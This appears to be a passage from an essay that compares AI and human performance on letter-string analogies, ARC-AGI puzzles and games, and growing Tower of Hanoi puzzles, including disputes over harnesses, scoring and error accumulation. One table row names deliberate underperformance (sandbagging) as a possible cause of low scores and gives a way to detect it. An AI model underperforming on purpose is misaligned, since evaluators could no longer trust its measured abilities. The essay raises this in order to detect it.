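| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Subtracting the human scores from those of the two models that did best in Latin gives these gaps, in percentage points:

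| Comparison | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o minus adults | −3 | −28 | −41 |
| GPT-4o minus children | +23 | −3 | −19 |
| Llama minus adults | −9 | −17 | −62 |
| Llama minus children | +17 | +8 | −40 |

GPT-4o scores well above children in Latin but 3 points below them in Greek, and it is already 3 points below adults in Latin. Both gaps are within the margin of error, which is about ±9 points for the children's Greek score and ±6 for the adults' Latin score, even if we treat a model's runs as independent. If we count only clear shortfalls, GPT-4o falls behind adults at the Greek level and behind children at the symbol level. Either way, it falls behind adults one level before it falls behind children.

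GPT-4o's extra loss from novelty depends much less on the reference group. Between the Latin alphabet and the symbols, GPT-4o lost 37 points, while adults gained 1 and children gained 5. The model's extra loss is therefore 38 points relative to adults and 42 relative to children. Eight-year-olds do worse than GPT-4o in the Latin alphabet, but switching to symbols doesn't seem to hurt their performance.

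Practice may have helped people keep their scores steady across alphabets. Each alphabet used the same five puzzles in the same order, so anyone who had worked out a rule in the Latin alphabet could reuse it. The models could in principle do the same, because each prompt included the conversation so far. In a smaller run without that history, Stevenson and colleagues found that most scores fell, but Llama's score on symbols rose from 20 to 43 percent. Some of Llama's apparent difficulty with novelty may therefore come from a long and confusing prompt.

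### How the test conditions affected the models

Each model's answer could be at most 10 tokens long. The answers are short, but the limit left the models no room to work anything out, while people could think for as long as they liked before answering. The limit may have been tightest in Greek. People saw Greek letters, but the models had to use names such as "alpha" and "beta", some of which take several tokens, so an answer with four names could approach or exceed the limit.

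Greek is also a doubtful step on a scale of novelty, because the models already knew the order of the alphabet. The researchers chose the spelled-out letter names because the models could recite the alphabet in that form. The order was new to most of the children, though, and puzzles in Greek letters are surely rarer than puzzles in Latin ones.

Stevenson's team repeated the test with the symbols sorted by their Unicode values, the numbers computers use to store characters. Claude 3.5's score rose from 40 to 72 percent, the same as its Greek score in that run. Gemma's rose from 4 to 36 percent, while GPT-4o's stayed at 60. Few people know the Unicode order, so sorting the symbols this way wouldn't help most people. Claude may have done better because it had processed the characters in that order before, which fits the view that it originally failed because the order was unfamiliar.

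The published materials also contain a mistake. The symbol list in the paper reads `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ { ? = :`, but the answer key for three of the five symbol puzzles doesn't fit it. For example, in the key `=` comes right after `{`, where the list has `?`. Adults scored 89 percent, so the list they saw must have matched the key, and the mismatch is probably a printing error. Anyone who repeats the study should confirm that the models received the right list.

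The scoring also affected the comparison. About 13 percent of GPT-4o's answers followed the literal rule, as *ijd* does in the opening example, while people gave almost no such answers. Stevenson and colleagues say these could also count as correct. Accepting them would raise GPT-4o's average over the three alphabets from 65 to 78 percent, above the children's 66 but below the adults' 89. GPT-4o's answers would still differ from people's, but it would be harder to call them failures of reasoning.

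### Counting or analogy?

GPT-4 did about as well as people on shuffled-alphabet puzzles when it could run code, but it solved only 21.7 percent of them without code. Webb and colleagues argue that the puzzles had tested a side skill, because a model has to count to find each letter's position in the shuffled alphabet, and language models are bad at counting.

One of the problems changes *qahv* to *qahm* and asks for the same change to *kwbf*. GPT-4 wrote code to look up the positions of *q, a, h* and *v* in the puzzle's alphabet. Counting from 0, they are 12, 13, 14 and 15. The letter *m* is at position 17, so the last letter moves forward by two. GPT-4 then applied the same step to *f*, at position 6, and got *t*, at position 8. Nobody had told it to use code or look for positions.

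Three further tests support this explanation:

- When the researchers told the version with code not to use it, the score was 22.5 percent, so the improvement came from the code and not from some other difference in the system.
- Letting GPT-4 write out its reasoning without code helped, but it still did worse than people.
- GPT-4 could identify the distance between two letters, from two back to two forward, only 10.8 percent of the time. Picking at random from the five possibilities would have scored 20 percent.

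The researchers also made up a second shuffled alphabet, in case the first was in GPT-4's training data. The version with code did about equally well on both alphabets.

"About as well as people" is a modest standard. In an earlier version of the reply, Webb and colleagues list 50 errors by GPT-4 with code on 120 problems, a score of 58 percent. It solved 19 of the 20 problems that required a later letter, but none of the 20 that required replacing a letter that was out of place. On 16 of those 20, it followed a different rule that also fitted the example. Of the ten problems where the extended sequence needed a step of two, it got nine wrong because it didn't use code to measure the step. It used code to measure the step on the tenth and got the answer right.

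Lewis and Mitchell argue that a solver needs to apply the ideas of "next" and "previous" to the alphabet in the prompt, and doesn't need the letters' numerical positions. A solver can see that *f* comes after *b* without knowing that *b* is the sixth letter. In their view, the code defeated the purpose of the test by turning an unfamiliar puzzle into a familiar one about numbers, such as 5 6 7 8 becoming 5 6 7 9. Hofstadter and Mitchell had designed the puzzles to avoid arithmetic. Webb's team also hadn't tried the code on symbols.

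Webb and colleagues answer that people also often solve a hard problem by redescribing it as one they know, and that GPT-4 found the redescription without help. That reply seems fair, since a person who numbered the letters on paper would still be solving the analogy. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, lists redescription among the steps that may have failed when the models worked without code.

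Counting can't be the whole explanation, however. GPT-4 identified next and previous letters almost perfectly in the checks, and many of the puzzles it failed required only a single step. But it couldn't say how far apart two letters were. This could be called a counting problem, but recognising how two things are related is also a large part of seeing an analogy. The two sides disagree partly about where to draw the line between counting and analogy.

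The most detailed evidence on this point comes from Stevenson and colleagues, who asked the models directly for the symbol one or two places before or after a given one, and also tested each rule by itself in a short puzzle. All the models could repeat a symbol in any alphabet, which requires no knowledge of the alphabet's order. In the symbol alphabet, they all had trouble moving two places forward and moving back. Moving two places might involve counting, but moving back by one hardly does.

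Claude 3.5 is the clearest case. It did well on the direct questions in all three alphabets, but its puzzle scores fell from 68 percent in the Latin alphabet to 46 percent with symbols. It could find a neighbouring symbol when asked but often couldn't use this ability in an analogy. That supports Lewis and Mitchell's view, at least for answers of 10 tokens or fewer. Webb's experiment shows that the same kind of failure can disappear when the model has the means to work through the problem, so the failure isn't evidence that these models had no capacity for analogy.

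### Where the series stands now

All of these results come from models released in 2024 or earlier, even though some of the papers are recent. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left out models trained for reasoning. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, a review from May 2026, still relies on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for its evidence on letter strings.

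Two papers have tested newer models on related tasks. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on analogies between words, which have no alphabet to reorder. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) used letter strings, but it tested small open models, including Qwen 3-4B, and included solved examples in the prompt. After two examples, the models could mostly move a letter forward. Moving one back was harder, as it had been for the models of 2024. A Gemma model got the changed letter right only 23.6 percent of the time, although it always copied the unchanged last letter.

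That study was mainly about what happens inside the models. It builds on work such as *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which found components in open models that convert words into abstract variables, continue the pattern among the variables, and look up the word that belongs in the answer. If models use such a mechanism on letter strings, they are doing more than recalling stored answers, but the mechanism might still fail in a shuffled alphabet.

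No one seems to have published results for a leading reasoning model from 2025 or 2026 on the shuffled or symbol alphabets, so the series has not been shown to be hard for current models. There is reason to expect them to do much better than earlier models, because they write out long working before they answer and many can run code, both of which helped GPT-4.

A new run would cost little, but it would need fresh alphabets, because the old problems have been on the internet for years, and an answer limit long enough for the model to reason. Running each model with and without code would show whether counting is still an obstacle. Testing both adults and children again would show how much any remaining crossing depends on which group the models are compared with.

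## A worked case: the three generations of ARC-AGI

François Chollet released the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 with his paper on measuring intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he founded with Mike Knoop, added a second generation in March 2025 and a third in March 2026. The puzzles are meant to require only basic ideas, such as objects, symmetry, and inside versus outside. No puzzle requires language or facts about the world.

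### One puzzle from each generation

ARC-AGI-1 uses the grid format that ConceptARC later borrowed. Each task usually has two to five pairs of grids that show the rule. In a simple task, every object falls to the bottom. Most tasks take only one or two steps of reasoning, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the puzzles.

ARC-AGI-2 keeps this format but makes several rules interact. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects, and place each one in the hole that matches its shape. In another, the solver stacks shapes on the left or right depending on their outline colour.

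ARC-AGI-3 replaces the pairs of grids with small games. The solver sees a 64×64 grid and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The solver isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the game cd82, in which one key rotates a container and another pours paint. The solver has to discover that the aim is to copy a picture in the top left corner, and that it must line up the container before pouring.

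The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced. The designers avoided games with a single mechanic that only grows in size or difficulty, so later levels should not just take longer, as a Tower of Hanoi does when disks are added.

### How hidden tasks protect novelty

The Foundation publishes some tasks and keeps the rest hidden for official scoring. ARC-AGI-1 had 800 public tasks and 100 private ones, with another 100 "semi-private" tasks added in 2024 for testing commercial models. The semi-private tasks are less secure because the tester has to send them to the model's developer.

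Hiding the tasks didn't fully protect them. Four competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private tasks and gave out roughly 10,000 scores. Chollet and colleagues warn that each score revealed a little about the tasks, so entrants could gradually tune their programs to them. Brute force was also a problem. The best entry in 2020 solved only 20 percent of the private tasks, but all the entries together solved 49 percent, mostly by searching through huge numbers of possible programs.

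For ARC-AGI-2, reviewers compared the tasks side by side and removed any pair that one program would probably solve. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's technical report on the third generation, describes a stricter test. Two games count as too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50 percent shorter than the two separate solutions combined. For two 1,000-character solutions, a joint program of 1,000 characters or fewer would mean the games are too similar. Like Chollet's formal measure of generalization difficulty, this test is based on how much one solution helps with another. It compares the games only with one another, so it can't show how similar they are to a model's training data.

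The third generation also has far fewer public tasks. It has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and have mostly different mechanics, so practising on the public games should help less.

### The people who set the human level

Two people attempted the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks and scored 97 and 98 percent. The Foundation has no larger study of its own for that generation.

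In the human testing of ARC-AGI-2, 407 people earned $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. A task stayed in the set only if at least two people had solved one or more of its test grids within two attempts. Participants solved 66 percent of the test grids they attempted. None of the background factors in the survey, such as occupation or programming experience, clearly predicted how well they did.

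For ARC-AGI-3, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game once, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level. With ten players, a game that one person in five can complete has a 62 percent chance of qualifying.

The Foundation says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, which means that someone solved each game and doesn't describe how a typical person does. The counts for the public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, or 42 percent. All ten players finished r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. The hidden games are harder, so people probably finish them less often.

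The forum user momom2 fairly objects to the contrast between "100%" for people and under 1 percent for AI, because the rules guarantee a high human score. Counting a game as solved if any two people finish it is like counting a FrontierMath question as solved if any of eight teams answers it. But calling the contrast "basically p-hacking", as momom2 does, goes too far, since the Foundation states its selection rule openly and needs some proof that the games are solvable.

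### One series or three tests?

The first two generations look like two steps of a series. All seven systems that Chollet and colleagues list for May 2025 did much worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's o3 scored 53 percent on the first generation and 3 percent on the second. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people take about 30 seconds on a task from ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds on one from ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues give a lower figure for ARC-AGI-2, about 160 seconds, but that is still much longer than 30 seconds.

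It is less clear what this series grades. ARC-AGI-2 tasks are more novel than ARC-AGI-1 tasks because they have less in common with patterns found elsewhere. They also require more understanding because they combine more rules, and more work because their grids are larger and contain more objects. A drop in scores from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 could come from any of these changes.

ARC-AGI-3 requires a solver to explore, choose a goal and remember what happened. The first two versions required none of this because they presented all the evidence at once. Scoring also differs. A score of 30 percent on ARC-AGI-2 means that the solver got about 30 percent of the tasks right, while on ARC-AGI-3 it could mean that the solver finished every game but took nearly twice as many moves as people. The three scores therefore can't be treated as points on one performance curve.

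The levels within a game are closer to a graded task series, because each builds on the mechanics of the one before. But a player who fails level three never sees level four, so the human standard on late levels comes only from people who passed the earlier ones.

### Scoring a game of ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out a measure called relative human action efficiency. It works like this:

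1. Count the actions that the AI took to finish each level. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them.
2. Find the human baseline for the level, which is the median number of actions among first-time players who finished it. If an even number finished, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts.
3. Divide the human number by the AI's and square the result. An AI that takes twice as many actions as people scores 0.25.
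4. Limit the level's score to 1.15, so that one lucky shortcut can't count for too much. An unfinished level scores 0.
5. Average the levels of a game, with level one counting once, level two twice and so on. The game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the AI finished.
6. Average the scores of all the games.

Real games have at least six levels, but this invented one has five:

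| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (limited from 1.56) | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 4.90. Dividing by the total weight of 15 gives 32.7 percent, which is below the maximum of 10/15, or 66.7 percent, for finishing four levels. An AI that finished all five levels but took 1.75 times as many actions as people on each would also score 32.7 percent. We can't tell from the score alone whether an AI failed to work out a game or worked it out slowly.

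The formula in the technical report applies the limit before squaring, which would allow level scores up to 1.32, but the report's text and the scoring page both give 1.15 as the maximum.

The original baseline was the second-best player's count. The Foundation switched to the median in April 2026, partly because luck had too much influence on some levels. It says the changes to scoring raised scores by about half a percentage point. The new baseline is still more demanding than "median" suggests, because people who failed a level don't count towards it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the Foundation's logs that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games. By this estimate, an AI could outperform the average tester and still score well below 100 percent.

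### The scores from 2025 to December 2026

The best ARC-AGI-2 score in May 2025 was 3 percent, and Chollet and colleagues treat scores under 5 percent as noise. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported a score of 37.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that by July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring above 90 percent on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

Specialized programs improved as well. The winner of the Foundation's 2025 contest, in which programs run offline on limited hardware, scored 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news summary of the results released on 4 December, reports that the new winner scored 91.25 percent.

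ARC-AGI-3 scores rose even faster. The table gives results on the semi-private games. The standard harness is the Foundation's common test software, and the provider adapter uses the memory features that a developer built for its own model.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | No result found |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | No result found |
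| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | No result found |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | No result found |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | No result found |

The December figures come from Faisal's summary. He also reports that the Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

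### The same model on two harnesses

The dispute over harnesses began in July 2026, when OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The model reasons privately before each move, and the official harness deleted that reasoning, including the plans behind the moves, after every action. The harness kept the earlier moves and short notes, but once this record passed 175,000 characters, it dropped the oldest part.

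OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the private reasoning and replacing the deletions with *compaction*, in which the model's software summarizes older material. Sol then scored 38.3 percent on the public games, up from 13.3 percent, and produced a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3 percent with Claude Opus 5's 30.2 percent. But Sol got its score on the easier public games and Opus on the semi-private ones, so the comparison doesn't show which model is better.

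Chollet replies in the same article that he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use. He says that using different settings for different companies may make comparisons less equal, but that this is acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

Astra's results in September showed how much the choice matters. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each setting for how much the model reasons. These are four of the six settings, with costs rounded to the nearest $100:

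| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,100 | 98.6% | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,700 | 99.9% | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,200 | 98.0% | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,800 | 96.7% | $23,500 |

Astra did better with the adapter at no reasoning effort than with the standard harness at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes that the software mattered more than the reasoning setting. If Astra had little private reasoning to keep at the lowest setting, most of its gain at that setting must have come from better handling of the visible record.

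The 62.7 percent measures how well Astra plays when it can retain only what it writes down. This figure is better for comparing companies because every model gets the same interface. The 99.9 percent measures how well Astra plays with memory features like those its customers can use. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared this figure with Sol's 7.8 percent. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the matching figure for Astra is 62.7 percent.

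The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because people remember their own thinking from one move to the next without writing it down. The adapter keeps the model's reasoning and summarizes its history. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that the high scores rely on "heavy prompt optimization", but that phrase describes the adapter poorly. The Foundation also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could run code and wrote programs to solve mazes and predict patrols. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and the tools together.

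ARC Prize and OpenAI agree on much of this. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the Foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that this was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The Foundation had expected that AI would still need more actions than people even after it learned to finish the games.

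OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people may look back on Astra as the first artificial general intelligence. The Foundation says it isn't claiming that, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It also says a future general intelligence should be able to manage with the standard harness, while OpenAI recommends testing with the settings its products use.

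The adapter's results show no crossing point, because Astra matched or beat the baseline on nearly every level. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent. This is below the baseline of 100 percent but above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, even though Astra played harder games.

### Practice, computing or general improvement?

The Foundation believes that training on similar puzzles inflated scores on the first two generations, whether or not developers intended it. A model can write new puzzles in the ARC format and attempt them, while a program checks its answers. Developers can then train the model on its successful attempts and repeat the process millions of times. With enough practice, even a hidden puzzle may be similar to one the model has solved.

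Gemini 3 Deep Think had almost certainly seen ARC material in training. Models receive ARC grids as numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor which colour each number stood for. Gemini's working still included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which is the correct code. It could have learned the code from public puzzles, and this evidence doesn't show how many points the exposure added to the model's score.

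A very small model gives better evidence of what practice can achieve. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch only on ARC data. It solved about 76 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks but only about 17 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports 35.69 percent on ARC-AGI-2 for another model of about this size. Specialized training can evidently produce a high score without broad ability, more easily on the first generation than on the second.

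Practice on the public games should matter less for ARC-AGI-3, but the Foundation's evidence is mixed. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and tested them on others. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of tr87 but left it at 0 on bp35. The Foundation concludes that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. But tr87 wasn't one of the three games, so this harness did carry over to at least one game it wasn't built around. And a smaller share of people finished bp35 than any other public game, so the score of 0 there may reflect the game's difficulty.

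Spending more on each puzzle has sometimes raised scores. In late 2024, a preview of o3 scored 76 percent on ARC-AGI-1 at about $200 per task and 88 percent at about $20,000, a gain of 12 points for a hundred times the money. In December 2025, a system that repeatedly refined Gemini 3 Pro's answers scored 54 percent on ARC-AGI-2 at $30 per task. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 52.9 percent at $1.90 per task. Better models had made scores at that level about 16 times cheaper to reach, so spending per task can't explain most of the later progress.

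On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's best standard run was also its cheapest, but it was still expensive compared with people. The adapter run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $342 for each of the 55 games, while the Foundation paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. These figures exclude the cost of training the model.

The best evidence for general improvement is the rise on the standard harness from 7.8 percent for Sol to 62.7 percent for Astra, because better memory features can't explain it. The models also play differently now. When the Foundation studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in the spring, it found that they often noticed what single actions did but didn't combine these observations. In the game cd82, Opus had learned to rotate the container by its fourth step and to pour paint by its sixth, but never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring.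 GPT-5.5 mistook another game for Breakout. Astra, by contrast, kept notes on objects, rules and planned moves in a compact notation that it made up as it played.

Better general reasoning would explain that change, but so would training on many invented games. ARC Prize doesn't discuss in its analysis whether OpenAI trained this way, and outsiders can't inspect the training data. Testing on hidden games in a new format would help distinguish these explanations, because practice on games like the current ones should be much less useful.

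## Other explanations for a fall below the human level

Test software alone can greatly change a model's score, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Many other features of a test can lower a score, and researchers need to rule them out before they blame a lack of understanding. Each cause below is paired with a test that should isolate it.

| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Faulty item | Have an outsider solve it, or prove by computer that it has a solution |
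| Misread format or rules | Ask easy questions about the rules, and accept answers in another form |
| Too little working space | Raise the limit, and check whether the failed answers had reached it |
| Accumulated slips | Restart the solver from a correct position at every step, and see whether errors are rare and scattered |
| Scoring that hides partial success | Rescore the same answers step by step |
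| Weak elicitation | Improve the prompts, tools and settings, and keep the items as they are |
| Missing knowledge | Supply the fact or method and test again |
| Deliberate underperformance | Train the model on a few correct answers, and see whether its score leaps on other items |

A single wrong answer is too little evidence to support a conclusion. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that the model's output may vary between runs, the question's wording may be ambiguous, or the grading software may misread the answer. Only a pattern of failures across similar items needs one of the explanations in the table.

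### A collapse on growing puzzles

The best-known dispute of this kind began in June 2025, when a team at Apple published a study of puzzles that can grow to any size. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted to avoid contaminated mathematics tests. Models had done worse on the 2025 edition of an American competition than on the 2024 edition, although people had done better, which suggested that the older questions were in the training data. The team used four puzzles:

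- **Tower of Hanoi**, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves with *n* disks.
- **Checkers Jumping**, in which *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the one empty space or jump over a checker of the other colour. The solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing**, in which *n* actors and their *n* agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
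- **Blocks World**, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks and can move only the top block of a stack.

They compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. Each model produced 25 answers per puzzle size, and Claude and DeepSeek could use up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

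Shojaee and colleagues report that ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones. Near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write less working, although they had plenty of tokens left.

In another test, the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle. Accuracy on Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping still collapsed at about the same puzzle size as without the algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that these models don't develop general problem-solving abilities and have trouble even following logical steps.

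No people attempted the puzzles, so the study can't show where AI performance falls below the human level. Students still made errors after Carpenter and colleagues taught them the full Tower of Hanoi strategy, and a typical person may well make a mistake when writing out 1,023 moves.

### Impossible crossings, short answers and programs

Within days, Lawsen (2025) published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. Its most damaging point is that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. A boat with three seats can't take six or more pairs across under the rules, but the study scored models as failing those puzzles.

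Shojaee and colleagues have since limited River Crossing to fewer than six pairs. They reply that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves. The correction therefore removes the results for six or more pairs but not the early collapse.

That early collapse may simply come from misreading the rule. In the paper's excerpt of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working on a puzzle with two pairs, Claude writes that the rule is unclear and treats a legal position as a violation. A comprehension check, such as asking whether a given position is allowed, would show how often misreading caused the failures.

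Lawsen also argues that models ran out of tokens or cut their answers short. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk answer needs roughly 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk answer needs 82,000, so only the 12-disk answer fits within the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues have removed the towers with more than 12 disks. But Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before nine disks, and an eight-disk answer needs only about 2,600 tokens.

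He suggests that the models chose to stop early, and quotes one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early can't explain most of the failures, because it would leave a correct but incomplete list of moves, and the models typically made a wrong move around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes another Tower of Hanoi test, with a 30,000-token limit, in which no answer was cut off.

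The instructions for Blocks World may have misled the models too. The prompt that Lawsen quotes specifies the *minimum* sequence of moves, which is much harder to find than just a valid one, but the simulator accepted any valid sequence. In the revised paper, the prompt appears without that word.

Lawsen's last objection is that writing out moves is the wrong test. He asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a program that solves the 15-disk tower, which takes 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy, with answers under 5,000 tokens, but acknowledges in a footnote that he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

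Shojaee and colleagues reply that tools would defeat the purpose of the test. They compare the model to a student who wants to use integration software in a mathematics exam. The teacher already has the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method.

The program is also weak evidence of understanding because it appears in many textbooks. A counterfactual variant would be a better test, such as one in which disks can move only between neighbouring pegs. Moving a tower of n disks from one end peg to the other then takes 3ⁿ − 1 moves, and the textbook program breaks the new rule within two moves.

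### How small slips add up

Suppose a solver makes each move correctly with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the answer. If mistakes on different moves are independent, the chance of completing *m* moves is:

chance of success = *p*^*m*

A ten-disk tower needs 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 moves. At 99.9 percent accuracy per move, the chance of success is 0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 36 percent, and at 99.99 percent it is about 90 percent. This table applies the same sum to other towers:

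| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% | 66% |

A solver that gets each move right 99 percent of the time will solve the five-disk tower in 73 percent of attempts but the eight-disk tower in only 8 percent, because the taller tower takes many more moves and each one is another chance to make a mistake.

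The sum can also be turned round, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) does, to give the longest task that a solver completes with probability *s*:

longest task = log *s* / log *p*

A model that makes each move with 99 percent accuracy has a 50 percent chance of completing 69 moves without a slip. At 99.9 percent accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693. That is ten times as many moves, but in the Tower of Hanoi it adds only three or four disks, so a model could become far more reliable while the point on the graph where it collapses barely moved.

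Giving a model more attempts won't necessarily show whether it fails through slips or lacks a method. Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning and ordinary models both failed on large puzzles even with many tries. But a solver that gets each move right 99 percent of the time would complete the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi only about once in 29,000 tries, so either slips or a missing method could explain the failures.

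These figures all assume independent slips, a constant accuracy per move and no self-correction. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that the last two assumptions don't hold for real models, because their accuracy changes over a long task and they sometimes correct themselves.

### Do the errors look like slips?

The Apple results don't fit a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, where an error rate of 1 percent per move would have spoiled about a quarter of its answers. But with eight disks, its first error typically came by about move 50. A constant rate would also put the first error at about the same move in every large tower. Claude got past move 100 with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. Its error rate per move must have risen with the size of the puzzle.

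A rising rate could still come from imprecise processing. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest that a model's attention, the mechanism that picks out relevant earlier tokens, is slightly inaccurate. The inaccuracies build up over a long task, and the model outputs a wrong token once their total passes a threshold. The accuracy depends on the task's length *c*, a noise rate *r* and the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go. With two directions, their formula becomes:

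accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

The table compares this with independent slips, choosing the error rates so that both curves pass 50 percent at length 100.

| Length | Independent slips | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

The second curve stays high for longer and then drops more steeply, so it looks more like a collapse. Raju and Netrapalli say the simpler formula fits their data badly. They tested their own formula on eight tasks with 200,000 prompts, using DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models.

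One task asked for the first *c* moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. The disks had shuffled labels, to rule out memorized solutions, and the prompt gave a simple rule for choosing which disk to move. The solver writes the move number in binary and finds the last 1. Move 12 is 1100, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as *c* grew, and the curve matched the formula. Raju and Netrapalli take this as evidence that the collapse came from an accumulation of small errors and not from a failure of reasoning.

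The fit shows that accumulated noise could produce such a collapse, but it is weaker evidence that noise did. A formula with two adjustable numbers can match many falling curves, and the paper reports that a different assumption about how errors build up fits about as well. The formula also did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all. It did fit when the prompt prescribed a method, so without that instruction Gemini may have been using different methods for numbers of different lengths.

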